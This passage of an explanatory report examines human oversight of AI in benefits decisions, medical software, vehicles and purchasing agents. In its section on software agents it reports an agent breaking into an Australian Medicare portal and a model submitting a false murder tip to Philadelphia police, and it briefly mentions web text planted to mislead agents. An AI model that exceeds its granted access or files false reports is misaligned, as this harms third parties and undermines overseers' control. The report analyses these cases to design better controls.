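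- monitor its performance and its adverse effects, with periodic human review where feasible;
- train and assess the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

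This list includes two of the five forms of control, periodic checks and review on request. The memorandum lets each agency decide what "suitable" means, and therefore whether a person must also see each decision before it takes effect. This is sensible for a government that runs everything from benefit offices to dams, but it also means that two agencies with identical tools can choose very different controls, and an auditor would struggle to show that either agency was wrong.

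The memorandum deals with self-assessment better than Canada does at Level I. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review every impact assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk, so the official can't later claim ignorance of a problem the reviewer raised. However, the reviewer still works for the agency and may feel pressure to agree.

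### Rules that fix the form

Lawmakers have specified the form of control for a few uses. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

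Suppose the cameras produce 100 false matches, and each checker wrongly confirms 40% of those they see. With one checker, the police stop 40 innocent people. With two who work independently, they stop 16. If the second checker can see that the first has confirmed the match and just agrees, the number goes back to 40, so the word "separately" matters as much as the number of checkers. The rule also makes the police miss more genuine matches. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of them, requiring both to confirm loses almost 10%. That loss is worth accepting when the alternative is a wrongful arrest, but less clearly so in a search for a missing child.

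EU or national law can lift the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. This leaves a large gap, because police and border authorities are the most likely users of such systems.

Some US states specify who must make or review a health insurer's decision to refuse care. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer may use AI to review treatment requests, but only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial made on those grounds.

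These laws are easy to check, and an insurer can't avoid them by scoring its system as low-risk. They also take less of clinicians' time than a rule that a clinician must make every decision, since the insurer can still approve routine requests automatically. But a licence only shows that the clinician is able to judge the case, and they may not have done so. The laws could also slow down difficult cases if insurers approve the easy ones within seconds and leave the others waiting for a clinician.

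### What one review is worth

An organisation can estimate where review does the most good by putting a value on each mistake. The net value of reviewing one output is:

*p* × *c* × *L1* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L2* − *k*

This adds money to the earlier comparison of errors corrected and introduced. As before, *c* is the share of errors corrected and *f* the share of correct outputs wrongly reversed, while *p* is the chance that the output is wrong. Each correction prevents a loss *L1*, each wrong reversal causes a loss *L2*, and the review costs *k*.

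Suppose the office's caseworkers correct 60% of errors and reverse 5% of right outputs, and each review costs $30. The office values the harm of a wrongful refusal at $2,000 and of a wrongful approval at $500.

| | Recommended refusal | Recommended approval |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the output is wrong | 20% | 2% |
| Loss averted by corrections | 0.20 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $240 | 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6 |
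| Loss caused by wrong reversals | 0.80 × 0.05 × $500 = $20 | 0.98 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $98 |
| Cost of the review | $30 | $30 |
| Net value | +$190 | −$122 |

Refusals are ten times as likely as approvals to be wrong, and each wrong refusal does four times as much harm as a wrong approval. Caseworkers can also make mistakes in review: wrongly reversing an approval takes the benefit away from someone who qualifies, while wrongly reversing a refusal pays someone who doesn't. Since nearly all recommended approvals are right, a caseworker reviewing them has far more chances to wrongly reverse one than to correct an error.

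Reviewing every approval would cost more than it saved, even if caseworkers never made a mistake. With a 2% error rate and a loss of $500 per error, each review would prevent an average loss of $10 and cost $30.

The difference is large over a month. This table compares three arrangements with following every recommendation, and assumes that 7% of refused claimants ask for a review, whether or not the refusal was right:

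| Arrangement | Reviews | Wrongful refusals corrected | New wrongful refusals | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every output | 10,000 | 180 | about 417 | −$752,000 |
| Review every refusal | 1,500 | 180 | 0 | +$285,000 |
| Review refusals on request | 105 | about 13 | 0 | about +$20,000 |

An office that reviewed every case would wrongly refuse more people than one with no reviewers. On these figures, the office should have caseworkers examine every recommended refusal, pay recommended approvals straight away and audit a few hundred of those approvals each month. The formula undervalues the audits because it counts only the error in the file, not what the office learns about the tool. The office can make the audits safer by requiring a second caseworker to agree independently before anyone stops a payment. Applying this rule to every approval would cut the average loss per review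 from $122 to about $33.

This is also a reason not to apply one form of control to a whole system. Canada's Level III, for example, requires a person to make the final decision on approvals as well as refusals. The clinician laws avoid this by restricting only decisions that go against the patient.

The conclusion about refusals doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Reviewing refusals is worthwhile as long as more than about 4.5% are wrong, or as long as a wrongful refusal costs at least $417. The weakest assumption is that caseworkers correct 60% of errors. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion answered only 18.5% of the questions correctly. With that figure for *c*, the value of reviewing a refusal falls from $190 to $24. An office that hasn't measured how many errors its own reviewers correct therefore doesn't know whether it gains much from review.

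### What the sum leaves out

The result depends on whose losses the office counts. The claimant bears most of the harm of a wrongful refusal, while the office pays for the review and saves the money it would have paid in benefits. If the office counted only the effects on its own budget, a wrongful refusal would look like a gain, and the formula would direct reviewers to the approvals. The office should publish the values it assigned to these losses so that claimants' representatives can challenge them.

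A claimant's right to a correct decision and to be heard shouldn't be weighed in this formula. If a complicated claim took $250 of a caseworker's time, reviewing the refusal would have a net value of −$30, but the claimant would be just as entitled to a correct decision. Even a correct refusal can wrong someone if nobody read what they wrote, yet the formula gives no value to being heard and counts a review that confirms a refusal as a waste of $30. An office can reasonably use the formula to decide where to put extra reviewers, but not to decide who has a right to a review.

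Averages also hide unequal error rates. With the improved model, only 30 of 1,500 refusals are wrong, and reviewing a refusal would lose about $30 on average, so the office might stop reviewing them. But suppose that 20 of those 30 errors fall on 100 claimants whose payslips are in another language. For them, one refusal in five is still wrong, and reviewing each of their refusals is still worth $190. The office will notice this only if it calculates *p* separately for groups whose documents the tool is likely to misread.

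## Controlling systems that act: medical devices, vehicles and software agents

A benefit claim can wait until a caseworker has time to read it, but a car that detects a pedestrian has to act at once. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second, so it would reach the crossing before a passenger could finish reading a request to approve the braking.

Human review can fail because a system makes too many decisions, as well as because it makes them too quickly. An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, many while the patient is asleep. Nobody could check each one, even though a large overdose can kill.

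People can still control such a system, but they have to make most of their decisions before it acts. For the pump, control could work like this:

1. The manufacturer and the doctor set limits in advance, such as a maximum hourly dose that the software can't exceed whatever the glucose sensor reports.
2. The pump monitors its own readings for signs of a fault.
3. If the readings stop making sense, it hands over to the patient, who takes a blood test and chooses the dose.
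4. If the patient doesn't respond, it falls back to a low, constant rate that the doctor chose earlier.
5. The patient can stop the pump at any time with a control that works even if the software has frozen.

The fallback is often the hardest part to design, because switching a system off can be dangerous. Some patients become seriously ill within hours without insulin, and a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle, but a program that buys office supplies can usually leave the order unsent.

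### Safety components in the EU

Besides the uses listed in Annex III, the EU AI Act classes some AI in regulated products as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), the AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I. These laws apply to medical devices, lifts, toys, machinery, vehicles and aircraft, among others. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale.

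A component can qualify as a safety component in either of two ways. The provider may intend it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or its failure may endanger them, whatever the provider intended. The European Commission gives examples in its draft guidelines:

| AI system | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops a robot when someone enters its work area | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent injury |
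| Program that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently | Yes, if a fault could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion | Dangerous failure |
| Program that times the closing of lift doors | Yes | Dangerous failure |
| Lane assistance in a car | Yes | Dangerous failure, if it steers unexpectedly |
| Program that aims a crop sprayer | Yes, if it could spray people nearby | Dangerous failure |
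| Program that plans heating around a household's habits | No | A fault causes only discomfort or higher bills |
| Music recommendations in a connected toy | No | A fault endangers nobody |

The lift doors show why a test based only on purpose would be too weak. A provider can truthfully say that its program exists to move people efficiently, even if a failure could leave a passenger caught between the doors. The Commission also counts late or missing outputs as failures. This suits systems that act quickly, because a correct command to brake can come too late to prevent a collision.

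The European Union amended these rules in the Digital Omnibus, two months after the Commission published its draft guidelines. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, performance or quality control is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Most of the draft's examples would probably be classified the same way. But the general definition also covers danger to property, which the new wording on failures doesn't mention, so it is unclear whether a convenience feature is a safety component if a fault could flood a kitchen without hurting anyone. The final guidelines could settle this. The Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

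Some product laws complicate the second condition by letting manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they follow official standards. In the Commission's view, a manufacturer that takes this option still has a high-risk system, since otherwise it could change the classification by choosing a different procedure. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer that adds high-risk AI can use the option only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Only one of those standards had been published by October 2026, so few manufacturers can use the option yet.

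The requirements that come with high-risk status also depend on the product. For medical devices and lifts, the Act's own requirements, including human oversight, apply from 2 August 2028. For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves nearly all the requirements to the laws of each sector. The Omnibus moved machinery into this second group. According to Eurogip, a French workplace safety body, manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments under the AI Act and the machinery rules. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A factory that buys an AI-controlled robot should therefore check the machinery rules for requirements on the robot's stop controls.

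The exemption for systems already on the market also covers identical units that the manufacturer sells later. A hospital that buys a device in 2030 could therefore receive one that never had to meet the requirements, so it should ask when the first unit of that model went on sale.

This route covers only physical danger. The Commission's draft excludes purely financial loss and damage to someone's reputation, so a software agent that empties a company's bank account is not a safety component.

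### Clinical decision software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to separate medical software that a clinician can check from software that the clinician must largely trust. Under a law of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so its maker doesn't have to meet the device rules. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is final but non-binding guidance, explains the four conditions. Software has to meet all of them:

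1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with the kind of medical information that clinicians discuss with each other or with patients, such as symptoms and single test results, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
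4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Small changes can move a tool from one side of the line to the other:

| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA enforces the device rules |
|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours |
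| Suggests a course of care for chronic low back pain | Suggests one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
| Drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |

The first three rows differ mainly in time. FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It adds that automation bias gets worse when people must act urgently.

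The tools in the left-hand column each give a single recommendation, which strictly speaking fails the third condition. FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, drew criticism, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The new policy gives developers more freedom, but FDA could withdraw it, since it is a decision not to enforce the law. Software that advises patients or their carers directly remains a device, because the law excludes only software that advises professionals.

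FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating who should use the software and for which patients, listing its inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data. In one of the agency's examples, a tool lists treatments for advanced kidney disease and describes how the patient's details match the criteria in a named guideline. A doctor can compare the guideline with the patient's file to see whether the tool has made a mistake.

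A language model that recommends a treatment from patterns in thousands of records is harder to check. Its maker can describe the training data and test results, which helps a doctor decide whether to trust the tool in general, but not whether a particular recommendation is right for the patient. As with scoring job applicants, it helps to have the model cite the guideline and the facts that support each recommendation.

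The exclusion from the device rules, like the EU's exemption for summaries, depends on a review that busy staff may skip. A hospital that buys software covered by the exclusion has to give clinicians time to do the review.

Software that fails the test is still lawful, but it counts as a device, and its maker has to meet the requirements for devices of that kind. This is sensible because a clinician who has time to check the advice can catch some of the errors. When there isn't time, the maker has to show in advance that the errors are few enough.

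### Handover and remote assistance in vehicles

Handover is hardest in cars, because the person taking over may have only seconds to understand a situation they weren't watching. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, the car must in most circumstances give an unresponsive driver at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in that time, and it has to keep driving safely throughout.

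Ten seconds is enough for many drivers to take back control from an automated vehicle, but not for all. In a 2017 simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers to resume control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and the slowest would have travelled about 800 metres in that time. Drivers might have reacted faster to an urgent warning, but someone can grab the wheel within two seconds and still not know that there is a motorcycle in the next lane.

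Driverless taxis rely on remote staff when they need help. Waymo, the largest US operator, told a senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants answer questions, such as whether a lane is closed, while the car continues to drive itself. This works because cars seldom need help and rarely all need it at once.

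In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars requested confirmation from an assistant, the requests piled up, and cars stood still while they waited. If 43 cars request help from one assistant at the same moment and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits 21 minutes for its turn.

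An operator that staffs its control room for an average day will have too few people in the emergencies that matter most. A driverless car needs a fallback that remains safe when nobody in the control room answers. Stopping isn't always enough, since a row of stationary taxis can block a fire engine. The fallback also needs as much testing as ordinary driving. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a good way to make a stopped car safe, but the software had misjudged the collision.

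### Two software agents, two ordinary tasks

Software agents can pay bills, book travel, delete files, submit forms and send messages. Most of these actions could wait for a person to review them, so speed is a smaller problem than in a car. It is harder to know in advance which tasks will lead to a serious action. Two incidents in 2026 began with tasks that few organisations would have listed as consequential.

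In the first, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information.

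Both OpenAI and the Australian government were slow to find out. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. OpenAI didn't email the agency responsible until 10 September. It used an address for tips from the public, and the agency didn't notice the message until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access, which happened during internal training and evaluation, and for its handling of the response. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "obviously unacceptable".

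The second incident took place on 18 July, during an automated test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a form for tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip the model submitted, in which it claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

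Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

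Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases as having had minimal real-world impact. The company has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Both incidents happened inside AI companies during testing, and the Australian one was found by searching billions of runs, so they are poor evidence of how often a commercial product would do the same. They do show that an organisation can't classify an agent by its task alone. An inventory entry that read "researches public spending" or "tries out web pages" would have passed as low-impact. The entry should also record the agent's permissions, because an agent with open access to the internet can reach a police form during almost any task.

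### Sorting actions

An organisation can sort an agent's possible actions by whether someone can undo them, how much money they involve, whom they affect outside the organisation, and what access they use.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Amount | Third parties affected | Access used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a refundable hotel room | Yes, until the deadline | $150 | Barely | Company card |
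| Pay an invoice by bank transfer | Often not | $4,000 | The supplier | Bank account |
| Delete old case files | Only from a backup | None directly | The people in the files | Right to change records |
| Send an email | No | None, unless it makes a promise | The recipient | Staff mailbox |
| Submit a tip to the police | No | None | Victims' families, investigators, perhaps a suspect | None beyond a public form |

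An action's worst property should determine the control it needs. Averaging the properties would make the police tip look fairly harmless, since it costs nothing and needs no password. Neither a spending limit nor a ban on logging in would have stopped it. The Medicare breach would look harmless in the first two columns, because the agent spent no money and there was little to undo, but the agent used access that nobody had given it.

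An organisation can make some actions safer by changing how it carries them out. It can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, move deleted files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, or release payments only at the end of the day. These delays cause little disruption and give people time to cancel an action that would otherwise be irreversible. They only help if someone checks during the delay, though a recipient who calls about a strange message may prompt someone to do so.

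Third parties deserve separate attention because they haven't agreed to the risk. A manager can accept some wrong orders of printer paper in return for faster purchasing, but can't accept a false accusation on behalf of the person accused.

### How often users approve

Many agents ask the user for permission before they act. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of these requests. At that rate, a user who has stopped reading the requests looks almost the same as one who reads them all, as with the caseworkers who agree with an accurate claims tool. The figure does not prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been fine.

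Users who must approve many requests are unlikely to read each one carefully. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 500 is harmful, the user sees a harmful one about once every five days. At ten seconds per request, reviewing them takes about 17 minutes a day, nearly all of it spent on harmless requests.

Experienced users seem to respond by changing how they supervise. In an earlier study from February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That can be a reasonable way to supervise a program that edits code, because programmers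 can usually restore the old version. It works much less well for bank transfers, because interrupting the agent after the money has gone is too late.

Limiting what the agent can access is a better way to reduce permission requests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining Claude Code to certain files and network addresses had cut these requests by 84% in its internal use. The agent could work within those limits without asking because it could do less damage.

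Singapore's government takes a similar approach in its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools, data and independence first, then decide when a person must approve what it does. Examples include before irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletion, when the agent behaves unusually, and when it would exceed a limit set by the user, such as a maximum price. It also warns that people who approve many requests may stop checking them properly. The framework leaves the exact thresholds to each organisation, which is reasonable because a $500 purchase matters much more to a small charity than to a hospital.

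### A permission table for a purchasing agent

The hypothetical benefits office wants an agent to buy its supplies. It places about 150 orders a month: 120 small ones averaging $40, 25 between $200 and $2,000, and five larger ones. The office could set these permissions:

| Action | Permission | Limit or check |
|---|---|---|
| Search catalogues and compare prices | Agent alone | Listed websites only; no right to submit forms elsewhere |
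| Order up to $200 | Agent alone | Approved suppliers; returnable goods; $600 a day and $6,000 in any 30 days |
| Order from $200 to $2,000 | One person approves | The screen shows the item, total price, supplier, delivery address and return terms |
| Order above $2,000, or anything that renews automatically | Agent prepares; two people approve separately | Staff place the order themselves |
| Cancel an order | Agent alone for its own small orders | Only while cancellation is free |
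| Pay an invoice | Payment program pays if the invoice matches the order and the delivery record | Bank account must already be on file; staff handle any mismatch |
| Email a supplier | Agent alone for standard order queries | Other messages wait as drafts |
| Add a supplier or change bank details | Never | Staff confirm by calling a number they already have |
| Delete purchasing records | Never | The agent's account has no right to delete |
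| Change its own limits, permissions or logs | Never | A different team controls these |

With these rules, staff approve 30 orders a month rather than 150. The small orders total about $4,800 a month, well within the limit, so the agent should seldom have to stop. If it often reaches the limit, either the office needs more supplies than expected or something has gone wrong, and a person should find out which.

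A limit on each order isn't enough. Without the daily limit, the agent could place 40 orders of $190 in an afternoon and spend $7,600. It could also split a $900 purchase into five orders of $180, perhaps only because the supplier lists the parts separately. The daily limit would stop it after the third order, but a smaller purchase, such as one for $500, could still get through in pieces without approval. To prevent this, the office should have the ordering system add together related orders from the same supplier. If the office divides the work between two agents, a purchase could also be split between them, so they should share one set of spending limits.

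The limits must also be enforced outside the model. If the office only tells the agent to spend no more than $600 a day, the agent may misread the instruction or find a case it doesn't cover, as happened with the form in Philadelphia. A supplier's web page might also contain text designed to mislead it. A payment card that declines purchases over the limit, or an account without permission to delete anything, works whatever the agent tries to do.

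The most the office can lose on unapproved orders depends on how quickly someone notices a fault. The maximum is about $600 if staff check the log every working day and $3,000 if they check once a week. If nobody noticed for eight weeks, roughly as long as OpenAI took to record the Medicare breach, the daily limit alone would allow $24,000 over 40 working days, but the 30-day limit would cap the total at $12,000. The office might recover part of the loss by returning the goods. To keep the possible loss small, it needs either low limits or frequent checks.

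When the agent reaches a limit or can't match an invoice, the safe fallback is to save a draft and tell a named member of staff. The draft should expire after a few days so nobody approves an old price. Unlike a driver on a motorway, the staff member can take an hour to respond without making the problem worse. For the few orders that can't wait, such as a replacement for a broken heater in a waiting room, the office needs someone who can buy the item without the agent.

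The stop control should block the agent's card and suspend its accounts, since the agent may be busy with something else when a message asking it to stop arrives. Several people should be able to use the control without first proving a fault. Stopping halfway can cause trouble, for example if the agent has ordered a new printer but not yet cancelled the old order. The ordering system should therefore keep its own list of open orders and unpaid invoices, so that whoever stops the agent can see what it left unfinished.

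## Making human review work and testing it

The estimate that the benefits office gains $285,000 a month from reviewing every recommended refusal assumes that caseworkers correct 60% of the tool's errors. The actual share depends on how long they have for each file, what information they can see, and what happens to them when they disagree with the tool. Managers control these conditions, and several laws now specify what they must provide. None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so the office has to choose one and test whether its reviewers reach it.

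### What the law requires of a reviewer

Colorado's law has the most detailed definition. The Colorado General Assembly defines meaningful human review as review by someone who has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and who:

- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available, such as the payslip itself;
- has training for the review;
- does not default to the system's output;
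- has enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The deployer does not have to show source code or trade secrets to the reviewer. The condition that the reviewer "does not default" to the tool's output is the hardest to check, because a caseworker can agree with the tool with or without reading the file.

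The draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published in August set out what this definition requires in practice. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. The reviewer needs training in the subject, in objective decision-making and in the information the tool used, and needs more expertise when the outcome is more serious. Senior managers may not steer the reviewer, and the deployer must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The deployer must also record who reviewed the case and when, what evidence they had, what they decided and why.

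The US Chamber of Commerce objected that the October version was still more prescriptive than the statute, which, according to Crenshaw, requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. That standard leaves out the conditions on primary evidence, defaulting to the output and understanding the output, which do most to distinguish a real review from a nominal one. The Chamber's objection to the finer details is stronger, because a small employer may have no one available who is both expert and independent, though the wording "whenever feasible" partly addresses this problem.

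The August draft also bars automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review, and Staney reports that the rules adopted in November keep this ban. The ban prevents a deployer from using one model to confirm another's mistake. Read strictly, it would also stop the reviewer from using a program to find the right page in a long medical report, though the law's exclusion for tools that only organise, translate or present information may still permit a search or translation tool.

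Two of the draft's examples show that the value of a review depends heavily on what the reviewer examines. In one, a landlord's system recommends against renewing a lease because of recorded violations, but the record omits that the tenant was cleared of some of them. Rerunning the system would not supply that fact, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. In the other, a shop refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low, and may stop there. This appears to conflict with the statute's condition on primary evidence. Robodebt's software also worked as its designers intended, and a reviewer who checked only that would have confirmed every false debt.

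These standards apply in Colorado when an affected person asks for a review after an adverse outcome. They are just as useful for the benefits office's check before a refusal takes effect. The adopted text may differ from the August draft in other details, so a deployer should compare the two on the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

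The EU AI Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 covers oversight of a high-risk system for as long as it is in use:

1. The provider must design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively.
2. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse.
3. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider builds them into the system, specifies them for the deployer to carry out, or does both.
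4. The system must enable the people in charge of oversight to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Both articles apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

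| Working condition | Colorado | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | Statute: approve, modify or override | Deployer must assign people with authority; the system must let them reverse the output |
| Access to primary evidence | Statute: must consider it where relevant and available | Not mentioned |
| Training | Statute requires it; August draft specifies the content | Deployer must assign trained people |
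| Time | Not in the definition; under the adopted rules, relevant when a deployer argues that its tool had no material influence | Not mentioned, though "support" could include it |
| Understanding the output's limits | Statute: intended use, limitations, inputs and main factors | System must make its capacities and limits understandable |
| No penalty for disagreeing | August draft: no steering, protection from retaliation | Not mentioned |

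The Act's requirements are stronger for the system the provider builds than for how the deployer organises the review. A provider can supply a clear screen and an override button, but the deployer can still give each caseworker 200 files a day. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so an inspector who thinks the caseload is too high would have to argue that the staff lacked "support". Colorado's definition fits individual decisions better because it requires the reviewer to look at the evidence.

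Data protection authorities fill part of this gap. In its guidance on AI and data protection, the ICO expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation, consider all the input data and take other factors into account. It warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may legally count as solely automated. The ICO has been reviewing this guidance since the UK changed its law in 2025, but the advice also fits the new test of meaningful involvement.

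The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on draft guidance on meaningful human intervention in March 2025. The guidance groups its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance. This is more practical than defining only the reviewer's role, because a well-trained caseworker can still fail if the screen is confusing or the deadline is too short. It also makes the organisation responsible for those failures, which answers part of Ben Green's complaint that oversight policies shift the blame to the person at the end of the process.

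The European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard, prEN 18229-1, that is meant to give providers in the EU more precise instructions on logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still unpublished in October 2026, so providers could not yet rely on it to show that they comply with Article 14. The benefits office can start measuring now how many errors its own caseworkers catch, since even a finished standard would not include that figure.

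### Staffing the review

A proper review of a refused claim might take 20 minutes: five to read the application, ten to check the payslips and medical evidence, and five to decide and write down the reasons. At that rate, reviewing 1,500 refusals a month takes 500 hours. If each caseworker has about 125 hours a month left after leave, meetings and training, the office needs four people who do nothing else. At two minutes each, the same reviews would take 50 hours, less than half of one caseworker's available time.

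A caseworker who has two minutes to read a 40-page medical report has three seconds per page and no time for the rest of the file. It doesn't take an experiment to conclude that this caseworker will miss the statement on page 31. A manager who schedules only 50 hours for review has decided that most of the evidence will go unread, even if the procedure manual requires caseworkers to read it.

Shortening reviews can also do more harm than the money it saves. In the earlier calculation, a 20-minute review cost $30, or $90 an hour including overheads. Cutting the time to two minutes therefore saves 450 hours, or $40,500, a month. If hurried caseworkers correct 20% of the errors instead of 60%, they correct 60 wrongful refusals a month instead of 180. At $2,000 each, the additional 120 uncorrected refusals do $240,000 of harm a month.

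Twenty minutes is only an average. The office might find that 1,200 of the files take 15 minutes and that the other 300, with long medical histories, take 40. That also adds up to 500 hours, but allotting exactly 20 minutes to each file would waste time on the simple files and cut short the reviews most likely to need the time. It is better to set the total hours and let caseworkers divide them.

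Demand varies too. If claims rise by a fifth in January, the same standard needs 600 hours. With only 500, the office must either cut each review to under 17 minutes or leave 300 files until February, and those claimants may have no income while they wait. The office should decide beforehand which staff it will borrow from other teams. It should also slow the tool down when the queue grows, since a program can produce refusals far faster than anyone can read them.

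### Designing the review

The point at which a caseworker sees an AI tool's suggestion affects how much they rely on it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose ways to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These obstacles reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an office that asks staff which screen they prefer may well choose a less effective one.

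Judging first also has drawbacks. Fogliato and colleagues tested it on 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Radiologists who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, perhaps because they had already committed to their own finding.

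Suppose this design raises the share of errors that the office's caseworkers correct from 60% to 70%, and the share of right refusals they reverse from 5% to 8%. They then correct 210 errors instead of 180, but make 96 new ones instead of 60, so the total number of correct decisions falls by six. However, 30 more families get money they are entitled to, while 36 more payments go to people who aren't entitled to them. Because the office valued avoiding a wrong refusal at $2,000 and avoiding a wrong payment at $500, the change is clearly worth making.

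Showing reviewers the AI's reasons helps when it makes the output quicker to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) demonstrated this with mazes. People relied less on a wrong AI when its explanation made checking the route much easier than solving the maze themselves. Explanations helped little when checking them took as much work as solving the maze. For the claims tool, "Income of $2,140 in March, payslip 3, line 6; the limit is $2,000" is a better reason than "income too high", especially if a click opens the payslip at that line. The caseworker can then see within seconds whether line 6 is income or a refunded expense.

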